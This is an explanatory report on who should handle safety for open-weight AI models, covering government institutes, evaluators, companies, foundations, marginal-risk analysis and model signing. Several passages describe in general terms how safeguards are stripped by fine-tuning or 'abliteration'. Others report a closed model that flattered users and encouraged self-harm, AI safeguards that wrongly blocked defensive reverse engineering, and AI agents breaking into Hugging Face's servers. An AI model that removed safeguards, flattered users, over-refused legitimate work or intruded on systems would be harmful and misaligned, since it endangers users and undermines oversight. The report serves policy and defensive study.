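# Who should build safety for open-weight AI models: government institutes, evaluators, companies and neutral bodies

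## Open-weight models and the work of making them safe

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude is closed, as are most of OpenAI's models. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block some of them, and quickly replace the model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of that control on release, and no other body automatically takes it over. Since 2023, government institutes, outside evaluators, companies and nonprofit foundations have each taken on some of the remaining safety work, but they haven't fully settled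 who is responsible for what.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a program that converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and they hold almost everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The rest of the program is short and mostly standard, so anyone who has the weights file more or less has the model.

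In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every meeting with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, divides access more finely, into seven levels. They run from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and APIs (which let other software send requests to a model on the company's machines), to weights, data and code released without restrictions. A release is open-weight once outsiders can download the weights.

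People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This is a problem for safety because a thorough audit would often need the data, while the weights alone are enough for misuse.

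Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts cumulative tracked downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier.

### Why safety is a separate problem

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people using a model for harm. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as training it to refuse. Others surround it, such as a separate program that reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Closed developers rely heavily on these external safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model at home can easily disable such filters. Shipping a filter with the weights therefore helps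 only with users who want one, such as honest businesses.

That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, which users can remove by tampering with the model. Tampering means changing a downloaded model to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples. Training on examples that pair harmful requests with helpful answers makes the model less likely to refuse. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, but according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can be enough to undo the resistance. Another technique, "abliteration", removes a model's tendency to refuse altogether. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", though this count doesn't show how many people use them.

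Fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, so few people can do it. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everybody else, which makes the average user's skill a poor measure of the danger. Closed models can lose their safeguards too. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used those services to remove safeguards, although the developer can at least inspect the training examples and shut the service down. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

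An open-weight model cannot be fully recalled after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop many casual users, but copies would remain on other sites and private disks. If OpenAI released a corrected version, it would help only the users who chose to install it.

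Releasing a model's weights also makes its use harder to monitor. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. It could do so because every request passed through its own system. By default, a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. Many customers, however, rent open models from specialised hosting companies, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts. This would not cover people who run the model on private machines.

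Responsibility for safety is also hard to assign because many parties can alter a model before it reaches users. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's work. One company might publish a model, a volunteer might shrink it to fit a laptop, a second company might fine-tune it for customer service, and a third might host it. If the product then gives a customer instructions for making a poison, any of the four might have introduced the fault, and each can plausibly blame another. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that the division of responsibility between developer and user "lacks established norms". In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still treated accountability for harmful modifications as an open question.

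### What openness is good for

Those considerations favor keeping weights private, but releasing them also has benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' or clients' records to an outside company. It can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes, whereas closed developers regularly retire their models.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, describes Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. Between May and September 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) and closed models cost $1.86, but closed models accounted for nearly 80% of usage. Nagle attributes this partly to switching costs and concerns about security and regulation,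 and partly to mistaken beliefs about quality. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit with a stake in open technology.

Open weights help competition because a new firm can start from another developer's finished model instead of training its own, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars at the top of the market. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing power.

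The case is stronger still for research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) compared 258 papers that needed access to weights with 137 that used closed models, and identified eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and merging it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly needed them. Only prompting (entering text and reading the output) worked equally well on closed models. Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights, so their sample shows how varied such work is but not how common it is. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) is more informative about how common it is, reporting that among 2026 papers that used a single family of language models, 44% used an open-weight one.

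Safety researchers are among those who benefit from open-weight models, since people outside AI companies can't study tampering properly without a model they can modify. Cyber defenders sometimes need open-weight models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their safeguards wrongly classified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

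### Marginal risk

Weighing such benefits against the dangers requires estimating a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose a model, once tampered with, explains how a dangerous virus spreads. If Wikipedia carries the same explanation, the release has given an attacker almost nothing, even if the answer looks alarming. But if the model can also work out why the attacker's laboratory experiment failed, which an encyclopedia can't do, the release adds risk that a tester should try to measure.

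Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 framework around this comparison. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies hadn't established the danger they described, though they could still be right about it.

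A serious weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the choice of baseline. Once one company has published a model that troubleshoots experiments, a rival's equally able model adds no risk by comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and warns that under the second, every release can look safe while the total danger grows. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the risk ends up 63% higher (1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63). Developers also use different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a single company that lowers its protections may give many others a reason to lower theirs.

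A fixed, pre-AI baseline would catch the accumulation. But a developer couldn't use it to judge whether holding back one model helps anyone when an equivalent is free to download, so a sensible decision probably needs both comparisons. Closed models complicate the decision further. The capability gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given set of tests. In July 2026, the UK government's testers put it at four to seven months for cyber skills. However, a closed model with the same skill poses a different risk, because it sits behind filters and monitoring, though these are imperfect.

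### The jobs

Somebody has to do the following, whether or not the law assigns it to them.

1. Set risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must add protection or hold a model back. Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, found no thresholds specific to open weights. They argue that these should be stricter than for closed models, and would weigh together where people deploy a model, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could extract from it, and how much harm society could absorb. They attach no numbers, so two honest developers could still read the same test results differently.

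2. Build safeguards that survive tampering. The best candidate so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot reawaken knowledge the model never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which such filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning biological hazards than methods applied after training. Results vary, though. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and no filter helps if the user simply supplies the missing information.

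3. Test before release. An open-weight model needs a tampering evaluation, a test of what a model can do after someone has deliberately tampered with it. The tester plays the attacker, fine-tunes the model for a harmful task and measures the result. Testing only the untouched model gives a lower bound on the worst case.

4. Decide on release. There are steps between secrecy and full publication, such as access for vetted researchers first. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that developers make this choice alone, with no shared standard to guide them.

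5. Watch use afterwards. Since the developer can't, the task falls largely to platforms and hosting companies, which can look for dangerous variants. Hidden marks in the weights may help to trace a variant to its source, but people who modify the model can often remove them.

6. Share reports of incidents. The first sign of trouble may reach a hosting company or a police force on another continent, and everyone who built on the same model may have the same flaw.

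7. Enforce rules. By the account of Tse and colleagues, European rules treat a person who modifies a model significantly enough as its new provider, with a provider's duties. Finding that person is another matter.

### Four kinds of body, four questions

Government institutes use public money to test models and advise on the results. The two main ones here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models or review a developer's tests, and belong to neither the developer nor the government. Companies train the models, host them, or sell the chips they run on. Neutral bodies, such as the Linux Foundation, host shared rules or tools for competitors and are meant to favour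 none of them.

Any of these organizations can be competent and sincere and still have reasons to ignore problems, so it helps to ask the same questions of each, starting with who pays it. A company that gives its weights away still has revenue to protect. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can keep selling subscriptions and API access after it publishes the weights.

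The next question is who grants an outside tester access. Before an open-weight model is released, the tester needs the developer's permission, as with a closed model. After release, the tester needs no one's permission, but a bad result can no longer stop the release.

An unwelcome finding may hurt the organization that makes it. A developer may have to delay a launch and may lose customers. An evaluator may not be invited back, a foundation may lose a paying member, and a government institute may lose the goodwill of ministers who want a domestic AI industry.

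Finally, a body without legal power cannot compel anyone, so it has to rely on persuasion and publicity. Even a regulator's power is mostly national. It can order a platform in its own country to remove a model, but it has little power over copies abroad. This is one reason the Singapore Consensus treats the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries.

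## 2023 to 2024: governments create safety institutes and decide to monitor open models

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute that week, and the United States announced one of its own. Neither institute had the power to compel companies, and in their first year the only models they tested before release were closed ones whose developers had invited them to do so. The US government dealt with open weights separately. In July 2024 NTIA, a telecommunications agency, advised it to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

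### Two institutes without legal powers

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states the new body's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

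Ministers wanted the state to test advanced models because companies ran most of these tests themselves and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only a government has. The institute is not a regulator. It doesn't certify systems as safe, and companies still decide whether to release them.

The UK government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed that much. It also gave the institute priority access to new public supercomputers. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also promotes AI in the British economy. Ministers presented safety and promotion as compatible because safer AI would encourage adoption, but a public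 warning about a popular model could easily improve safety while discouraging adoption.

The US Department of Commerce put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Much of the institute's early work came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which directed the department to write guidelines for testing powerful models. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in March 2024, far less than the British taskforce had started with.

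Both institutes were publicly funded and did not need income from AI companies, but they depended on the companies for access to their models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to give the British taskforce early or priority access, and the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered access before and after release. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested new versions of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. A company that disliked the results could have declined to take part the next time.

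### Why open models fitted badly

British ministers put open models within the institute's remit in a single sentence of the founding paper, and listed "responsible open-source innovation" among possible research topics. But the institute's testing method suited developers that keep control of their models. Such a developer gives the testers an early version, the testers find a way around its safeguards, and the developer adds a filter before or after launch. Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can avoid such fixes.

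A developer may also release a model without talking to an institute first. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass copies of a file directly to one another. An institute without prior access learns of such a release when everybody else does, and there is no central host it can ask to take the file down.

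Once a model's weights are public, an institute can publish a harsh report without risking its access to the model, but its findings come too late to change the release. Early warning is therefore more valuable, and it was the main idea in the advice that the US government commissioned.

### What NTIA had to answer

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy and, like NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce. In his order, Biden asked the department, through NTIA, to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing the weights of certain models, and to recommend policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and reviewed existing research. It then published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

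The order limited the question to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. NTIA interpreted the size requirement as a minimum of 10 billion parameters and pointed out that size is a poor measure of danger. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to count. NTIA's answer also left out some of the best-documented harms of open models, because people were already using models far below the threshold to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.

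NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with published weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from search engines, other ordinary technology and smaller models. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. NTIA included the last condition because a ban can't recall weights that are already public, and said the condition mattered mainly for policies that restrict release. It also rejected the idea that publishing an unsafe model is fine if equally unsafe ones exist.

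NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more help than the internet did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialised data or improved their reasoning. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and suspected that deceptive messages, such as phishing emails, would be the biggest near-term problem. NTIA acknowledged that these judgements about mid-2024 models showed little about later ones. Most research examined models that were already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

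### Monitor, but keep the option to restrict

NTIA compared three policies. Restricting the release of weights could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it would hamper safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would do little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also said that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for software code. Leaving open models alone or subsidising them would burden developers least but leave the government poorly informed about new risks. NTIA chose the third policy, monitoring, which costs public money and may require companies to disclose sensitive information. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

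Its plan was a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it.

The government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of advanced models, and would require them where it had the authority. It would use closed models for early warning, because open models tend to gain the same abilities months or years later. NTIA expected the US institute's tests of leading models to provide some of this warning. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. For every risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

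To evaluate the evidence, they would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track the capability gap, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

If the risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would act. It might require a licence before release, allow a model only as a hosted service, or order platforms to remove restricted weights. It might instead leave the model unrestricted and control a later step toward harm, such as the sale of dangerous materials. NTIA mentioned export-control law as one possible legal basis but didn't examine the legal authority in detail.

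An appendix to NTIA's report uses a hypothetical case in which a language model helps somebody build a weapon. A grid lists possible responses based on how much training the person would still need and how hard the materials are to buy. If the person would need a doctorate and the law tightly controls both buyers and sellers of the materials, the suggested response is to do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier can sell to anyone, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could succeed even with tightly controlled materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA offered these entries as illustrations, to be replaced by experts' judgements.

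The plan works only if the government can act before a dangerous ability reaches open models. NTIA observed that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model. Few legislatures could pass a contested law within the four to seven months of warning that UK AISI later estimated for cyber skills, though an agency that already had the necessary powers might act in time. In 2024 NTIA acknowledged that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, let alone respond to them. The plan also provides no early warning if an open-weight developer reaches a dangerous ability first.

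### NIST's guidance on misuse

On 26 July 2024, four days before NTIA's report came out, the US institute released the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1, which covered both open and closed models. The guidance was voluntary and mainly addressed the companies that first develop a model. It recommended that they anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, deploy only once they had the risk under control, respond to misuse afterwards, and publish what they had done.

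Parts of this suit open weights poorly. For example, a company that is about to publish its weights has little reason to guard them against theft. NIST recognised that publishing weights severely limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse, but it offered only vague advice, saying that developers should consider other ways to spot patterns of misuse and plan how known incidents would affect their next release. More usefully, it advised evaluators to assess what an attacker with the weights could achieve, which is the purpose of a tampering evaluation.

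The think tank TechFreedom (2024) noted that NIST had asked commenters how its draft guidance could better reflect different ways of releasing a model. The software trade association SIIA (2024) objected that the draft treated all the models it covered as more or less alike, although a developer's ability to foresee misuse depends on how open the model is.

The fullest criticism came from the AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta that includes developers of open models. It complained that NIST expected developers to withdraw access, monitor use and moderate a model's behaviour after release, and that this contradicts the nature of open weights. NIST had made allowances for models that can't be withdrawn, but these gave open developers little to do, so the complaint had some force. The AI Alliance also wanted the businesses that adapt and deploy models to have duties. It argued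 that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising terrorist threats are the same technical task, and that the original developer can't know which one a customer has in mind.

It also accused NIST of assuming safety methods that were missing, according to NIST's own list of unsolved problems. It asked NIST to adopt marginal risk, as NTIA had, but overstated the difference between the two agencies. NIST's first draft had already told developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker.

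Chan and Anderljung, of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the draft but asked NIST to specify which models it covered. Without that detail, small developers couldn't tell whether the advice was for them.

NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January. In the accompanying notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it credited feedback from more than 70 experts and listed support for developers of open models among the main changes. NIST explicitly applied the guidance to marginal risk and added "if necessary" to the objective of protecting a model from unauthorised access. It suggested offering a model as a hosted service first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. It also recommended that developers of open models keep a channel for reports of misuse and work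 with hosting platforms to counter versions that people modify for harm.

NIST also described what eight other groups could do, including cloud companies, hosting platforms, outside evaluators, government agencies and the public. A hosting platform, for example, could forbid harmful uses in its terms and look for violations. This was a more realistic picture of how open models reach users. It spread the work across more groups, but because all of it was voluntary, none of them was accountable for doing it.

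The second draft softened some wording. In the first draft, a developer that couldn't manage the risk was to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a deployment. The corresponding passage in the second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it, although an appendix still lists stopping development as a possible measure. The AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter safety rules, was also favourable in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

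### Agreement at Bellagio

Outside government, people from rival camps were reaching a similar position. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought experts together in Bellagio, Italy. Eighteen people signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which listed seven points of agreement and seventeen open questions. The signatories included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep their best models closed.

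The signatories agreed that open and closed models both have a lasting place, but that a few models, mostly future ones, may be too risky to publish straight away. They recommended "precautionary friction" for those models, such as a staged release. They saw openness as a matter of degree that involves more than weights, and thought publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do. They said release decisions should rest on marginal risks and benefits, with stricter tests for more capable models. They also said developers should explain these decisions, which always involve value judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The group warned against equating open models with open-source software, whose behaviour people can analyse much more fully by reading the code.

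They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had so far released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgement tentative because nobody had a good way to measure a model's overall effect. They also noted that small models built for harm had received too little attention.

Participants did not settle the harder questions. Some hoped that better tests would show how close a model was to being dangerous, while others expected people to keep disagreeing about the threshold for danger. Participants also disagreed about whether collecting reports of AI incidents would lead to fixes.

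Bateman and colleagues were cautious about government testing because secret national-security tests are hard for outsiders to trust, industry may capture the testers, and politicians may misuse or misunderstand the results. Biden's order made some companies share safety test results with the government but didn't specify what decisions those results would inform. The group advised treating the new institutes as experiments that would eventually need a full review. It also raised two alternatives without endorsing either. Companies and civil society could create independent foundations to set the standard for releasing a model, or developers could buy large insurance policies, which would give insurers a reason to discourage recklessness. Who should decide on a release remained one of the open questions.

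### A joint test on Llama

In November 2024 the institutes and their counterparts met in San Francisco for the first time as an international network. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led the members in a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. An open model was convenient because every participant could obtain the same weights without negotiating access.

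The pilot tested general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model invents facts that aren't in the text it is supposed to rely on. The institutes learned that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results, so scores from two countries weren't necessarily comparable. This was useful groundwork for shared testing, but the pilot didn't measure how dangerous Llama could become after tampering.

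A later exercise led by Singapore dealt more directly with safety. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and found that the models' safety behaviour varied between languages.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST published the second draft of its guidance on misuse risks. The revocation ended the duty to report test results to the government. The guidance had other legal foundations, including a 2020 law on AI research. It was still a draft in August 2025, but it remained an active project, according to a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024).

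Both institutes continued under new names and went on to test open models after release. The network also continued and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

NTIA advised the Biden administration, at its request, against immediate restrictions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to publish weights. Thresholds were supposed to accompany NTIA's advice, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues still knew of none specific to open-weight models.

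## 2024 to 2025: nonprofits and foundations write guidance and build shared tools

While the British and American governments were setting up their institutes, nonprofits and industry foundations began working on the same problems. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found in 2016, published guidance on who should do what to make open models safer. Mozilla and Columbia University gathered experts to identify missing safety tools, then launched an organisation to build some of them. Two industry bodies worked on digital signatures for models, and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built a tamper-resistant safeguard with UK AISI. None of these bodies can compel developers, so their work matters only if developers trust it enough to use it.

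### Dividing duties along the chain

On 11 April 2024 Partnership on AI and GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, held a workshop on safeguards for open models. Fifty experts attended, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, and an official from NTIA, which was then preparing its own advice, gave the opening remarks. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) set out the results that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*.

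They argued that policy concentrates on the company that trains a model and overlooks the others that handle it. They described a chain of eight kinds of actor, from suppliers of chips and data to app stores, social networks and users, with evaluators working at several points. Their example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, a harm that NTIA's report mostly left out. The original developer can screen its training data. The developer and anyone who fine-tunes the model can add filters, a hosting service can remove models tailored to make such images, and an app developer can build in detection and a way to report abuse. Social networks can then limit the spread of any images that are still made.

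Srikumar and colleagues listed 15 measures, of which ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The original developer has the most to do. It should filter its training data, test the model for misuse and let outsiders test it too, give guidance and safety tools to people who build on the model, and publish a licence that forbids harmful uses. The original developer and app developers share the job of marking AI-generated content. Companies that fine-tune models or build apps should add safeguards suited to their own product, and hosting services should moderate the models they carry. Srikumar and colleagues also relay a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard in testing than closed ones, because less can be done after release. They mention fine-tuning a model to behave as badly as possible as part of testing, which amounts to a tampering evaluation.

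Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that some of these measures are weak. Nobody knew how to build a watermark into a language model's weights, and a person running the model at home can leave out the watermarking step. Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, and a strict one may drive users to less restricted models, which would reduce investment in the safest ones. A hosting service that reviewed every model before upload might become a publisher instead of a neutral platform. They also distinguished recklessness from deliberate misuse, and suggested that misuse may call for defences outside AI, such as security protocols in biology laboratories.

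They presented their table of duties as an initial consensus and put question marks next to several entries. The participants also had a stake in how the duties were assigned. GitHub co-hosted the workshop and was one of the hosting services whose duties were under discussion. Its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) counts about 1.6 million AI-related repositories on the platform.

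Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance recommended against openly releasing the most capable models, as Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) notes. By November 2024, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) included advice for developers who release advanced models openly, and again divided the duties among several actors.

### Missing tools

Companies that build on an open-weight model have to find their own content filters, and in 2024 the available tools were scattered and often incompatible.

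Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held a meeting on safety for open-weight AI models in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, just before the government institutes' network met there. More than 45 people took part, after a working group of twelve had spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) contains the proceedings. The contributors included employees of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, and also of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry. The hosts already favoured openness. In 2023 they had coordinated an open letter, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison".

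The meeting produced a research agenda with five parts:

- how the communities that AI affects can help to design safeguards
- content classifiers, the programs that sort acceptable material from unacceptable, that people can adapt more easily and use on images and sound as well as text
- a map of the safety tools available for open models, and of the gaps
- the requirements for safe AI agents, which act on a user's behalf
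- the harms that governments' and large companies' definitions of safety leave out

The map of gaps is the most practical part. Existing filters for child sexual abuse images compare a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known images, so they miss new and AI-generated ones. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for testing a model's safety in this area, and laws against possessing such material make it hard to share test data. Filters for other harmful content mostly handled English text in chatbots. Many benchmarks covered general content safety, but they followed no common standard. Few tools could monitor a model once it was in use.

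François and colleagues concentrated on accidents, careless deployment and misuse by people with little skill. They left expert attacks and most changes to a model's initial training for other work. That focus suits a company trying to build a decent product on an open model, but it does little about a capable team that strips out a model's safeguards and republishes it.

After the meeting, Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Camille François, who led the proceedings, became its president. ROOST is a nonprofit that gives away safety software that large platforms would otherwise build privately and small ones would do without. It started with child protection and has since released Osprey, which helps platforms investigate and act on abuse in real time, and Coop. ROOST says that the social network Bluesky uses Osprey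 and a small team at Kyodo uses Coop.

ROOST's tools work near the end of Partnership on AI's chain, where people share content. They have no effect on someone who makes abusive images with a model on a private laptop until the images reach a platform that uses the tools. ROOST can therefore limit some of the damage from open models, but it doesn't make the models safer.

### What signing a model proves

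A model may pass through several hands before anyone uses it, and an attacker could substitute a doctored copy under a familiar name. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) lists this and training on poisoned data among the risks of open models, and notes that attackers have already exploited some of the risks it describes. Software publishers have long signed their programs digitally to guard against doctored copies. In October 2023, Google (2023) described how to do the same for models, building on its work with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF is part of the Linux Foundation, with which Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in 2026.

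Version 1.0 of OpenSSF's signing tool came out on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, who work at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, say that it handles models of any size and format. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the model's files. A hash is a short string of characters that comes out differently if anybody changes even one number in the weights.
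2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, much as people log in to a website with a Google account. This saves the publisher from having to guard a secret key for years, though OpenSSF's tool also accepts ordinary keys and certificates.
3. The software signs the hash and ties the signature to that identity. Sigstore keeps a public log of signatures, in which a publisher can look for any that somebody else made in its name.
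4. The publisher distributes the signature with the model.
5. The user's software calculates the hash again from the downloaded files and compares it with the signed one. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for checking a model asks for both the claimed identity and the identity provider.

If the check succeeds, the user knows that someone in control of that identity signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. This is useful to a hospital that wants Alibaba's own version of Qwen rather than someone else's.

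But a valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent can have one. So can a model that learned a hidden flaw from poisoned training data, because the flaw was there before anyone calculated the hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes signing as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which overstates what signing confirms when the training data was poisoned. Someone who removes a model's refusals can also sign the result under their own name, and it will pass the check for that name. The signature doesn't prove that the signer trained the model. An attacker can also distribute a model without a signature, so signing protects only people who require a signature or use a platform that requires one.

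Signing could still help establish who is responsible for a fault in an open model. If everyone who altered or passed on the model had signed their version, an investigator could find out who released which files and then test each version for the fault.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance, has taken the idea further. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, which its board approved in September 2025, aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata (the information that accompanies it). A signed record of a safety test would show who vouched for the result, but not whether the test was any good.

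### Teaching a model less

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from EleutherAI and UK AISI, describes the filtering experiment behind much of the later optimism about tamper-resistant models. The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology before training began, rather than training a finished model to withhold what it knows. They then tried hard to teach the model what it had missed.

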